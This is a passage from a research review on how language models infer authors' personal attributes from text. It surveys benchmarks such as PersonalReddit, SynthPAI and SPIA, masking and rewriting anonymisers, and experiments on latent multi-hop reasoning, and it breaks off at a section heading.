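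GPT-4 proposed labels for what each comment revealed, and a person corrected them and added hardness levels from 1 to 5. The researchers then combined the labels for each character, and 83% of the combined labels matched the original profiles. Because the characters were invented, their true attributes were known, which makes this a rare measurement of how often a careful reader is right. The figure may overstate the reader's accuracy, because the reader had GPT-4's suggestions and the comments were full of deliberate clues.

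The researchers kept only the labels that matched the profile, which left 1,110 in the final dataset. This makes the answers true, but it discards every case where the human labeler was wrong and a model might have been right. Like PersonalReddit, SynthPAI therefore can't be used to test whether a model infers more than human labelers do, even though its creators knew the characters' true attributes.

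GPT-4 again did best of the 18 models, at 76%, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus close behind. GPT-4 got 80.0% on location, 73.9% on occupation and 66.7% on income. Most models scored about ten points lower than on PersonalReddit, and the ranking was roughly the same. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the fact that real people sometimes state their age or city outright, which the characters avoided.

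They also showed 40 people a mixture of real and synthetic comments, and the participants told them apart 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. So single comments look real, but this doesn't show that the clues in a whole profile are realistic. A character instructed to reflect a profile will keep returning to it, and the clues will nearly always be consistent with each other, whereas a real nurse may write fifty comments about football and never mention work.

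One SynthPAI character, whose correct occupation is taxi driver, says that after turning 30, "folks respected me driving them around more". In a real comment, this line would fit anyone who gives friends a lift. Taxi driver becomes a likely answer only if the reader assumes the line was written to hint at a job. A model that has learned how other models write such hints could do well on this text without being equally good at inferring facts about real people, much as Garg's classifier partly learned how GPT-3.5 plays a rich user.

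Scores on the public datasets have not risen much. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, tested newer models on unaltered text before trying out their defence. On SynthPAI, GPT-4o scored 70.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.5%. On the 525 synthetic examples, they scored 71.2% and 68.4%, compared with 73.7% for the original GPT-4, even though both newer models are more capable in most other respects. Differences in how the two teams ran and scored the tests may explain part of this, but many of the remaining errors may also come from ambiguous clues that better reasoning can't resolve.

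### What people expect a text to reveal

If most readers could follow these inferences but few would think of making them, a model could seem superhuman just by being thorough. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested something close to this with 240 American adults. (Google lists a 2026 version under Wang and Feamster.) They chose 32 short SynthPAI texts, each revealing one of the eight attributes. Every participant saw four texts and rated how likely it was that a language model could infer each attribute.

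On average, participants spotted the revealing attribute 48% of the time. Picking ratings at random would have given 40%, because two of the five ratings counted as a yes. 8% of participants spotted all four, and 14% spotted none. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

The figure for occupation is well below chance, so participants weren't guessing; they saw no job in those texts and said so. When the answer was occupation, they most often chose age, perhaps partly because texts like the taxi driver's mention an age.

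This result is better evidence that people underestimate what their writing reveals than that models infer things people can't. The participants never had to name a city or a job, so it doesn't show that people are bad at attribute inference. Someone might easily guess that a comment about a palace in Munich was written there, yet doubt that a computer could. The participants also had about 20 minutes for the whole survey, while PersonalReddit's labellers sometimes spent more than half an hour on one profile.

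### A newer test with the same scale

Models scored higher in tests from 2026, but on different material. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced SPIA, which reuses the five hardness levels and covers 675 documents, consisting of European Court of Human Rights judgments and synthetic online posts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 91% on both kinds, and accuracy fell as hardness rose. Human annotators agreed with each other on 91% of the attributes in the judgments and 94% in the posts, so the test has little room left to show improvement.

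The score is high partly because the labels include names and email addresses that the text states outright. Annotators rated about three-quarters of the labels as easy. When a model has to infer the attributes, results still vary a good deal from one attribute to another. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) rated what GPT-5.2 Thinking inferred about users from their chats, and gave high ratings to 90% of its answers about languages, 67% about current residence and 45% about family.

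SPIA's examples show the problem with the hardness scale even more clearly than PersonalReddit's. At level 2, a reader has to calculate someone's age from their year of birth. At level 5, a reader has to infer that a lawyer practising in the Turkish city of Mersin has a college degree. The annotators rated this as very hard because confirming it meant looking up the rules for admission to the Turkish bar, although a classifier would need only the word "lawyer" to infer the degree.

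SPIA also tests inferences about everyone a document mentions. In the court judgments, these people are mostly applicants, lawyers and witnesses who didn't write the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred their attributes about as accurately as those of people in the online posts, so a high score on this kind of test doesn't require a model of the author.

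## Experiments that remove or control the clues

A score on unaltered text doesn't show which words an answer depended on. To find out, an experimenter can delete one kind of clue, such as place names, ask the model the same question again, and count how many of the right answers stay right. The experimenter can also show the model only the suspected clue and see whether it is enough.

The effect of deleting a clue should depend on how the model combines clues. If only "hook turn" points to Melbourne, the model should stop answering Melbourne when the phrase is deleted, and should still answer Melbourne when given the phrase alone. If a ferry, a stadium and a toll each add some evidence for a city, each deletion should make the model a little less certain. If the answer depends on two facts together, such as winter in July, the model should fail to infer it when either is missing.

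Some arithmetic makes the last case precise. Let s be the logarithm of the odds that a system gives one answer over another. The experimenter deletes clues A and B separately and together, and calculates

> s(both) − s(only A) − s(only B) + s(neither)

A classifier that adds up scores for single words always gives a result of zero. For example, if the ferry and the toll each raise the odds fivefold, the result is 3.2 − 1.6 − 1.6 + 0 = 0. But if "winter" and "July" each leave the odds of the southern hemisphere unchanged and together raise them twentyfold, the result is about 3.0, which such a classifier cannot produce.

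Most published experiments are less selective than this. They come from privacy research, and to measure how much protection deletion gives, they delete every clue a tool can find.

### PersonalReddit after masking

Staab and colleagues ran the PersonalReddit comments through Azure Language Service, a Microsoft product that finds names and similar items in text. They removed everything it labelled as a place, address, person, organisation, event, date, age, number or sum of money, including words for types of people such as "husband", even when its confidence was low. They replaced each deleted character with an asterisk. GPT-4 then answered the same questions about the five attributes the tool covers: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

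GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55% after the tool deleted every place name it recognised. The results by hardness level cover all five attributes. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of labels.

| Hardness level | Labels | Correct before masking | Correct after masking | Net loss of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% | 77 |
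| 2 | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% | 33 |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% | 13 |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% | 12 |
| 5 | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 1 |

Staab and colleagues conclude that masking quickly loses its effect as inferences get harder. They treat level 4 as an exception because its clues are often names that the tool deletes, such as that of a local event. The hardest inferences may survive because they depend on reasoning, which masking can't remove, but this explanation goes beyond their conclusion.

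The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. At level 5, GPT-4 got 9 of 13 labels right before masking and 8 afterwards, a drop of one label. Two more failures would have made the drop 23 points, larger than the 19 points at level 2. Levels 3 to 5 together went from 115 correct answers out of 146 to 89, a drop of 18 points. The only clear contrast is between level 1 and all the others. It arises because a level 1 label means that the text states the attribute, and the tool is designed to delete such statements.

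GPT-4 still got 44% of the level 1 labels right. Either the tool missed some of the statements, or people who say outright where they live or what they do also leave other clues.

### What a masking tool leaves behind

A masking tool looks for names, numbers and dates, so it misses many other giveaway phrases, probably including "hook turn". In the Singapore comment from PersonalReddit's examples, the tool would delete "malaysia" but probably leave "kaypoh" and "leh", which a word-counting classifier could easily learn from posts by other Singaporeans. In Rahimi and colleagues' list for Philadelphia, "septa" is an organisation's name, but "jawn" is an ordinary noun. GPT-4 could therefore still have used lookups to reach its 55% accuracy after names were removed.

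*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero et al., 2024) gives an example of a comment that masking fails to anonymize. The writer calls the "left shark thing" hilarious and says they walked over to see it live after their final exams. Left Shark is the nickname of a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl, held in Glendale, Arizona. A careful reader identifies the event from the nickname and Glendale from the event, then infers from the walk and the exams that the writer lived there. But a reader who simply associates "left shark" with Glendale gives the same answer.

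Deleting a clue can also change the kind of inference a text requires. In another of their examples, a writer says they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now. Without the "25", a reader has to know that the iPhone came out in 2007, subtract 9 to get a birth year of about 1998, and compare that with the date of the comment. GPT-4 may therefore have reached some of its right answers on masked text through chains of reasoning that it didn't need for the original. The published scores don't separate these from answers it could read directly from clues the tool missed.

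A model can also keep answering correctly after clues are removed because there are few options to choose from. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Azure masking of short Reddit-style questions and answers reduced a language model's accuracy on location from 59% to 10%, but its accuracy on income went from 74% to 76%. The clues to income may have been ordinary words about rent and budgets, which the tool ignores. The model may also have got many answers right by choosing the most common of a few income bands. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to know how often that guess alone is correct.

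### What language models had to rewrite

Anonymisers built on language models can remove clues that masking tools miss. In Staab and colleagues' system, one copy of GPT-4 guesses the writer's attributes and explains its guesses, another rewrites the text to remove the clues, and the cycle repeats. On 426 of the shorter PersonalReddit profiles, masking lowered GPT-4's accuracy over all eight attributes from 86.7% to 66.3%. Three rounds of rewriting lowered it to 45.3%, and five rounds to 41.6%.

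When GPT-4 rewrote the profiles without seeing the guesses, five rounds gave less protection than two rounds with them. Evidently a model misses some clues in a text when it is only told to remove them. In one printed example, the first round removed direct references to the writer's sex. The guessing model then relied on subtler phrasing, and after the second round it could no longer tell the writer's sex.

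Rewriting hid authors' cities much more thoroughly than their countries. When the label was a city, GPT-4 was right 24.6% of the time after masking and 1.3% after three rounds of rewriting. For countries, the figures were 59.2% and 46.1%, and the third round did not lower accuracy further than the second. Usually only a few specific phrases reveal a city, and a rewriter can find and replace them. An author's country affects spelling, vocabulary and topics throughout a text, and always guessing the United States would probably do fairly well on Reddit.

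In some cases, the rewriter had removed every mention that the writer was a woman but kept the topic, such as which shade of lipstick she liked. GPT-4 still guessed her gender correctly from the topic, just as a word-counting classifier does. Staab and colleagues call this bias and leave open whether such a text counts as anonymous.

Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, show that hiding a writer's occupation may require rewriting most of a sentence. They tried to hide that the writer of "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" was a software developer. Azure changed nothing, and a paraphrasing program replaced "code" with "program". Some language models changed "faulty code" to "glitches", which still sounds technical. A small model that Kim and colleagues had trained for the task wrote "Figuring things out like they're puzzles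 to be solved!" The clue was the vocabulary, so a word-counting classifier trained on enough labelled text would learn to associate "debugging" with developers.

They tested their model on comments by 25 of the invented people in SynthPAI, and on 500 newly generated texts about the same people, in which the clues were part of the context and not explicit keywords. GPT-4 guessed the attributes, with half a point for near misses on location and occupation:

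| Attribute | SynthPAI comments, original | After three rounds | Harder texts, original | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 46.3% | 0.7% | 89.1% | 25.9% |
| Occupation | 65.2% | 7.9% | 77.9% | 39.4% |
| Income | 61.2% | 43.9% | 70.7% | 57.7% |

More of the inferences survived rewriting in the harder texts. Either reasoning from context or more frequent repetition of hints could explain this. These texts were harder only in the sense that they were harder to clean. Before any rewriting, GPT-4 scored 85% on them over all eight attributes, compared with 63% on the SynthPAI comments, so they were easier to draw inferences from.

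The income scores are more informative. If GPT-4 inferred income mainly from the job and the city, as in the ferry example, removing the clues to both should have made its income guesses much less accurate too. On the SynthPAI comments, GPT-4 identified almost no locations and few occupations after three rounds, but still chose the right income band 44% of the time. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern with their own anonymiser and a smaller guessing model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 74% to 7% on location and from 51% to 17% on occupation, but only from 51% to 41% on income.

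Most of these surviving income answers probably didn't come from a correctly inferred job and city. The comparison is imperfect because not every comment had a label for all three attributes, and a vague idea of the job, such as "office work", may be enough to infer an income band. But direct clues to spending, or a guess at the most common band, would explain the result without any chained reasoning.

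Yan and colleagues also tested what kind of help an anonymiser needs. One aid was a list of the words that received the most attention inside a small language model just before it answered a question about the writer. The other was a step-by-step explanation of how a reader might infer the attribute. They measured GPT-3.5's accuracy on the rewritten text, where lower figures mean better protection:

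| Help given to the anonymiser | GPT-3.5's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 37.1% |
| Word list only | 31.6% |
| Explanation only | 31.4% |
| Both | 26.9% |

The explanation and the list helped equally, and their combined effect was about the sum of their separate effects. If most of the inferences required chains, one might expect the explanation to help more. However, a list can help against chains too, because a chain starts from particular words that the list can point out to an anonymiser. The explanation also may not describe how the guessing model reached its answer.

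*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* describes its method as breaking up "evidence chains", which it defines as sets of cues in the text that jointly support an inference. These sets have no order and need no intermediate conclusion, so the definition fits pooled clues as well as it fits chained reasoning. In the paper's main example, the cues are daily routines, social habits and living arrangements, none of which reveals much alone.

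### The posts behind an inference

*GraphProfiler* describes a system that traces each inference to particular posts. GPT-4o extracts places, jobs, habits and the relations between them from a person's posts and stores them as a graph. To answer a question about the person, the system retrieves part of the graph and cites the entries it used, each of which links to a post.

One test set, PANDORA, contained real Reddit histories. The researchers used 208 users whose flair gave their age and sex, and discarded comments flagged as stating either. GPT-4o got 80.8% of the ages and 88.5% of the sexes right. In the median answer, it cited 2.6% of the user's posts for age and 3.1% for sex.

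Such concentrated evidence doesn't rule out the pooling of scattered clues in favour of lookup. These users had an average of 450 comments each, so 3% is 13 or 14 comments, which is enough for pooling. A single comment may also contain a whole chain, like the one by the teacher without a Magister. The percentages are low partly because of the design, since GPT-4o could cite only entries that the system had retrieved.

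The researchers then gave GPT-4o only the cited posts, without the graph. On SynthPAI, it correctly inferred 58.2% of the attributes from these posts, compared with 4.9% from an equal number of random posts by the same person. On PANDORA, the figures were 51.9% and 7.5%.

The gaps probably exaggerate how much more the cited posts reveal than random ones. A coin toss would get the sex of half the PANDORA users right, so a score of 7.5% on age and sex together suggests that GPT-4o mostly declined to guess from random posts. The cited posts alone were often not enough, since the full system scored higher, at 86.7% on SynthPAI. The paper suggests that some attributes depend on weak cues that the graph helps to organise, and combining cues in this way would be pooling.

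In the reverse experiment, the researchers chose 30 users from each dataset whose attributes the system had inferred correctly. They deleted posts, rebuilt the graph and asked again:

| Dataset | Before deletion | Without the cited posts | Without as many random posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDORA | 100% | 73.3% | 88.3% |
| SynthPAI | 100% | 66.4% | 80.9% |

The cited posts matter, because deleting them lowered accuracy by about 15 points more than deleting random ones. Some of the remaining losses are probably noise. The researchers started only with correct answers, so a few would become wrong if the system reran on the same posts. The cited posts may also have been longer than the random ones, because the researchers matched the number of posts but not the number of words. On PANDORA, deleting the cited posts lowered a measure of similarity to the original history by 2.8 points, compared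 with 0.2 for random posts.

Most answers survived the removal of the posts that GPT-4o had cited for them. An answer that depended on one phrase in one post, or on a chain with an irreplaceable step, would not have survived. The histories must therefore contain substitutes, either several phrases that are each enough or many weak clues. This is unsurprising for age and sex, which affect much of what people write. On SynthPAI, the losses were largest for location, place of birth, income and sex, which suggests that those attributes depended more on particular posts.

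One SynthPAI character illustrates pooling. The character's posts mention budgeting, part-time work and being a student, and the system inferred a low income. Deleting random posts didn't change the answer, but deleting the cited posts changed it to a medium income. All three clues suggest a low income, so a score that adds them up could reach that answer too.

### Messages that never name the attribute

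*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) controls the clues more tightly by setting what information the writer has. The writer is an AI assistant that replies to routine messages on behalf of an invented user, for example about a hotel booking. Its memory contains ordinary facts about the user and sometimes also three records that point to a sensitive attribute, such as high blood pressure, Judaism or a low income. A second language model sees the assistant's reply, but not the memory, and makes up to three guesses about the user.

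The control condition uses the same user and task, but the memory lacks the three records. Suppose the second model names high blood pressure in 30% of cases with the records and in 5% without them. The leakage due to the records is then 25 percentage points. Subtracting the control removes lucky guesses and correct inferences from the rest of the user's profile. The scores on masked and rewritten text include both kinds of correct answer.

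When Huang and colleagues told the assistants not to overshare, three of the five models named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. After subtraction, the second model still inferred it in 25.2% of cases with GPT-6.1 Sol, 16.3% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 16.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures cover only tasks that didn't require the assistant to act on the records. They are worst-case rates, because a case counted if any of five replies revealed the attribute.

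The inferences can still be lookups, because Huang and colleagues counted an attribute as named only if the reply contained a word from a short list. For Judaism, the list is "Jewish", "Judaism" and "Jew", so an assistant can ask for a kosher meal, or for a return before sundown on Friday, without naming the religion. A reply that mentions carrying insulin doesn't count as naming diabetes. A request for a low-sodium dish suggests high blood pressure almost as directly. A word-counting classifier would probably learn all of these associations from a few hundred labelled messages.

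Other clues are ambiguous. "Non-alcoholic drinks" is a clue for both pregnancy and Islam. It suggests pregnancy when it appears with pasteurised food, and Islam when it appears with a request for no pork. The second model has to use more than one clue to tell these apart, but adding up a score for each clue would be enough.

The assistant could leak an attribute that its memory didn't name. When Huang and colleagues removed the attributes' names from the records, so that a tax document still listed insulin but no longer mentioned diabetes, leakage from GPT-6.1 Sol barely changed. It was 20.6%, compared with 21.0% for the original records, counting only the second model's first guess. More reasoning by the assistant didn't consistently reduce leakage, which was 24.8% at low effort, 21.0% at medium and 23.9% at high.

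The assistant wrote every word of the message, but the diabetes or religion is the user's, so the second model can answer correctly without representing the assistant.

### A word counter on the cleaned text

Accuracy can also fall while the clue remains in the text. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) edited medical case descriptions, replacing words that revealed a patient's sex with their opposites, such as "she" for "he" and "husband" for "wife". This misled GPT-4o mini about the sex of 74% of the patients. Judged by accuracy, swapping the words protected patients better than deleting them.

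Duong and colleagues then told the model about the swap. Its average probability for the correct sex rose from 25% to 77%, although the text hadn't changed. A low score may therefore mean only that the guessing model lacks the information needed to use the clue.

A word-counting classifier trained on the swapped descriptions would learn from the labels alone that "husband" now goes with men, so it would do about as well as it had on the originals. Similarly, a classifier trained on masked Reddit comments could learn how much "leh", "jawn" or "hook turn" reveals about location without the names. Its score would be the right baseline for GPT-4's 55% on location, much as Garg's classifiers are the right baseline for probes.

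None of these studies trained a word-counting classifier on the cleaned text, and possibly nobody has. PersonalReddit is too small for it because its 232 location labels are spread over many places. The older Twitter collections would work better because they have tens of thousands of users whose cities are known. A researcher could mask the names in all the tweets, train a classifier on most of the users, and compare it with a language model on the rest.

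The classifier would probably lose much of its accuracy, since many of the most useful words for locating Twitter users were place names. If it still matched the language model, the remaining clues would not require chained reasoning. If the language model did better, that might be partly because it knew local words that were too rare for the classifier to learn. To rule that out, the researcher could test both on users whose informative words all occur often in the training tweets.

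## Experiments on multi-step reasoning itself

A language model that names the ferry commuter's pay band can usually explain its answer, going from the clues to a city and a job, and from those to a salary. An experimenter can test whether the answer depended on the toll by deleting it from the text, but this doesn't show whether the model worked out the city before the pay, or reached the pay some other way and wrote a plausible explanation afterwards.

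General-knowledge questions are better than real comments for testing multi-step reasoning, because researchers know exactly which intermediate fact each question requires. They can also ask the model for each fact separately, to check that it answers correctly. For example, completing the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps requires recalling that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call Texas the bridge entity, because it connects the two facts.

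But "Dallas" and "Austin" also occur together in many texts. A model that associates "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin" gives the right answer without using Texas. This direct association is a shortcut, like a word-counting classifier's link between "RS" and Swiss men, which uses no information about conscription. A model may also guess correctly, for example by completing "in the country of" with "United States" just because such sentences often end that way.

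### Answering without writing the steps

In written reasoning, often called chain of thought, a model writes out steps before its answer. In latent reasoning, it carries out the steps inside the network. Experimenters test for latent reasoning by making the model answer immediately.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each reasoning step separately inside Llama 2. One of their 45,595 prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity, the intermediate answer linking the two steps, is Stevie Wonder. They started with a prompt about another song, such as "Thriller", changed the song to "Superstition", and measured whether the network's internal state moved towards the name "Stevie Wonder". It did in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

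They then pushed the internal state further towards Stevie Wonder. In about 60% of cases, this moved the model's predictions closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% if each had a 50% chance of occurring. But at their actual rates, unrelated effects would coincide in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases, so the averages are not evidence that one step leads to the other. The results varied widely by type of question, and for up to 23% of the 52 types, both effects appeared more than 80% of the time.

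These measurements concern what happens inside the network, and a model can show both effects and still give a wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) counted right answers instead. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles. But Johansson is American, so a model could get this right by associating her name with the United States.

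To exclude such questions, they removed every question whose subject and answer appear together in any of 4.8 billion documents. This collection stands in for the training data, which most companies don't publish. They also discarded a right answer if the model gave it even when the question left out the person's name, or if the model wrote down the intermediate fact first. They counted only the remaining questions for which the model knew both facts separately.

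Models scored about three times as high on a similar set of questions without these precautions. In an older test about celebrities, the subject and answer of 85% of the questions appear together in a single public training collection.

| Questions | Number in the set | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate fact is a country | 166 | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Intermediate fact is a year | 6,975 | 5.7% | 6.7% |
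| All questions | 7,232 | 7.6% | 8.4% |

The overall scores are low mainly because nearly all the questions have a year as the intermediate step. Only 91 have a city or a university, too few to say much about either. The models could clearly do some latent reasoning, since they answered most of the questions on topics such as the national anthem of the country where a given university is located. Yang and colleagues speculate that models see facts about countries together more often during training.

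The intermediate fact in the inference from PersonalReddit's moon landing comment is a year of birth, the type these models handled worst. In the inference from the ferry comment it is a city, the type for which there is the least evidence.

The most convincing evidence for latent reasoning in this study comes from OLMo 7B, a small model. Its training data is public, so the researchers could confirm that the subject and the answer had never appeared together in any training sequence. At some point in training, OLMo answered 13 of 110 such questions correctly, and in 12 of these cases it had learned the two separate facts first. So latent reasoning can develop without a shortcut, though in this model it rarely did.

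### Why knowing both facts is not enough

A model can know which state Dallas is in and what the capital of Texas is, and still fail to combine the two facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on small networks that they trained from scratch on invented facts. Every fact appeared on its own during training, but only some also appeared as parts of two-step questions.

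The networks learned to answer new two-step questions if the last fact in the chain had appeared in other two-step questions during training. If that fact had only appeared on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued.

This happened because the layers process a text one after another. In these networks, the lower layers looked up facts, and the upper layers mostly turned the result into an output. In a two-step question, the network found the bridge entity only around the fifth of its eight layers. The upper layers then had to look up the second fact, but they had learned to do this only for facts from two-step questions. A person with the same limitation could recall the capital of Texas on reading the word "Texas", but not on working out that the state must be Texas.

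Zhang and colleagues then changed the network so that its internal state passed through the same layers twice. On the second pass, the bridge entity reached the layers that look up facts, and the network could answer every type of two-step question.

If large language models have a similar problem, knowing what jobs pay in different cities may not be enough to infer a writer's income. GPT-4 predicted income well from census records, but those records include the job and the area. It might not have been able to use the same knowledge for a city it had only inferred, at least without writing the city down.

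Chained reasoning can fail even when the text supplies every fact. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens of text. In seven short sentences, the test gave the birth years of three people, said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked when someone in the second group was born. Nearly all the models scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years.

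Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, the design most language models use, did clearly better, at about 50%. A model would also score 50% if it followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.333). Most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements. The same models were right at least 99% of the time when a short text stated the year directly, so memory wasn't the difficulty.

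These models had been trained only to predict text, with no further training in following instructions or reasoning. They were small by 2025 standards.

### Larger models

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested much larger models with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Hardly any text is likely to connect Tesla with radon, so a shortcut is improbable. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would be right less than 5% of the time.

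| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four steps. The Gemini scores are a little uncertain because users can't turn off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt started the answer for it and marked a response wrong if it included any reasoning, but the service may occasionally have hidden some reasoning.

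Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, the model answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step questions. The failure that Allen-Zhu found in small models therefore doesn't occur in all language models.

Another of Greenblatt's comparisons separates pooling facts from chaining them. Some questions asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and Leonhard Euler's age at death. Others asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum.

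| Model | Sum of two facts | Element with that atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |

A network can look up both facts in a sum at once, just as it can use the ferry, the stadium and the toll together as evidence for a city. Even winter and July, in the hemisphere example, only have to be considered together. But the network can't find the element until it has the sum, just as it can't find the pay band until it has the city. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but the drop is far too large for that to be the main reason. A model may therefore be very good at combining clues and still be poor at using what it concludes from them.

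The newest results go further. In a LessWrong post, Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models on 24 handwritten questions. One asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave Belgrade's airport its name. Other versions describe Belgrade less and less directly, so that each requires more steps:

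| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The right answer is the same in all four versions, so a habit of naming that element can't explain why accuracy falls. But each percentage comes from asking a single question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how reliably the model answers that question. Other questions of the same length could be much easier or harder. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra manages four or five steps and Sol two or three.

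Astra repeatedly sends its internal state through some of its layers, much as Zhang and colleagues' redesigned networks did. Subramani suspects this explains much of the improvement. According to the post, OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model being more intelligent in general.

These results affect how to read the older experiments on writers. When Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4 for only an answer, it probably didn't work through several steps without writing them out, given how badly it did on Greenblatt's questions. A model like Astra could do so even when it answers immediately.

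### Looking inside the network

Right answers to carefully chosen questions are indirect evidence of chained reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic looked for direct evidence by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence about Dallas. They broke the network's activity into features, which are recurring patterns that mostly correspond to recognisable concepts, and estimated how strongly each feature influenced later ones.

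Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for the idea of a capital then activated others that made the model more likely to say "Austin". The tracing also showed a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin, which the model used at the same time as the route through Texas.

The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said "Dallas", and no association between Dallas and an answer could have produced the capital of California. The answer must have depended on the state the network represented in the middle of the computation.

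The same experiment could test how a model infers a writer's income. As the model reads the ferry comment, a researcher could replace its internal representation of the expensive port with that of a cheaper city. If the model uses the city to estimate pay, the estimate should fall. If the estimate doesn't change, the model probably based it directly on words like "hospital" and "nights".

Longer chains of reasoning may look less orderly. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how two small models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, answer questions that take two to four steps. They copied a model's internal state at a given layer into a separate prompt and checked which names the model then produced. If the steps happen in order, the first intermediate entity should become readable in an early layer, the next one later, and the answer last.

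At the end of a four-step question, Llama 3 showed the reverse:

| What becomes readable | Average earliest layer |
|---|---|
| First intermediate entity | 19.4 |
| Second intermediate entity | 13.2 |
| Third intermediate entity | 6.1 |
| Answer | 4.2 |

The first intermediate entity appeared sooner at another position in the text, just after the question's subject, but even there it appeared at layer 5.6 on average, after the answer was already readable. Liu and colleagues conclude that the early layers recall many loosely related possibilities at once and that later layers select among them. They compare the early recall to intuition.

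This doesn't contradict the tracing of the Dallas question, which has two steps, because Liu and colleagues found no such reversal in two-step questions. They also didn't remove questions that a shortcut could answer, so the early answers may partly come from shortcuts. A name that is readable in an early layer may also have little effect on the final output. When Liu and colleagues disturbed the early layers at the end of the question, GPT-J's answers got worse than when they disturbed the subject. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3, the stronger model.

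A model that infers a writer's city might similarly have "Melbourne" available as a guess before it has processed the clues that support it. This would still be more than a lookup if later clues could change the guess.

### Turning written reasoning on and off

Writing the steps down removes most of the difficulty with two-step questions. On the questions without shortcuts, GPT-4o's score rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could reason in writing. Once the model has written "1984", it only has to recall who hosted the Olympics in 1984, which takes one step.

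This suggests a test for attribute inference. If a model infers some attributes by lookup and others through a chain of steps, writing out the reasoning should help much more with the chained ones. The closest tests use other tasks, and their results conflict.

*Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3-8B questions drawn from fact-checking sites and measured the share of its answers that contained sensitive content. The share was 74% without written reasoning and 84% with it. The paper suggests that reasoning helps the model combine harmless public facts into a sensitive conclusion. But the measure also counts false claims and remarks that damage somebody's reputation, so the increase may have little to do with inferring personal attributes. When the model also had to review and edit its answers, written reasoning lowered the share from 47% to 42%.

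In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer eight attributes from a speaker's voice, using recordings mostly from public lectures. Written reasoning raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points on income and 22.1 on accent, but it lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy on income by 13.7 points and Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on weight by 23.5.

One possible reason is that some judgments about a voice are hard to put into words, so a model that has to explain its answer may abandon a good guess. Some of the scores are also strange. In the main results, Kimi-Audio was right about income only 2% of the time, far worse than picking one of a few income bands at random, so it probably made a systematic error. In any case, inferring income from a voice requires few of the facts about tolls and wages that the ferry comment requires.

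A direct test would give one model the same written profiles with its reasoning turned on and off. Each inference would need to be labelled with its number of steps, because PersonalReddit's hardness levels mix chained inferences with obscure lookups. A larger gain on the chained inferences still wouldn't be conclusive, because Desai and colleagues found that more reasoning also helped a model recognise accounts it knew only slightly, which depends on recall.

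### What a written explanation leaves out

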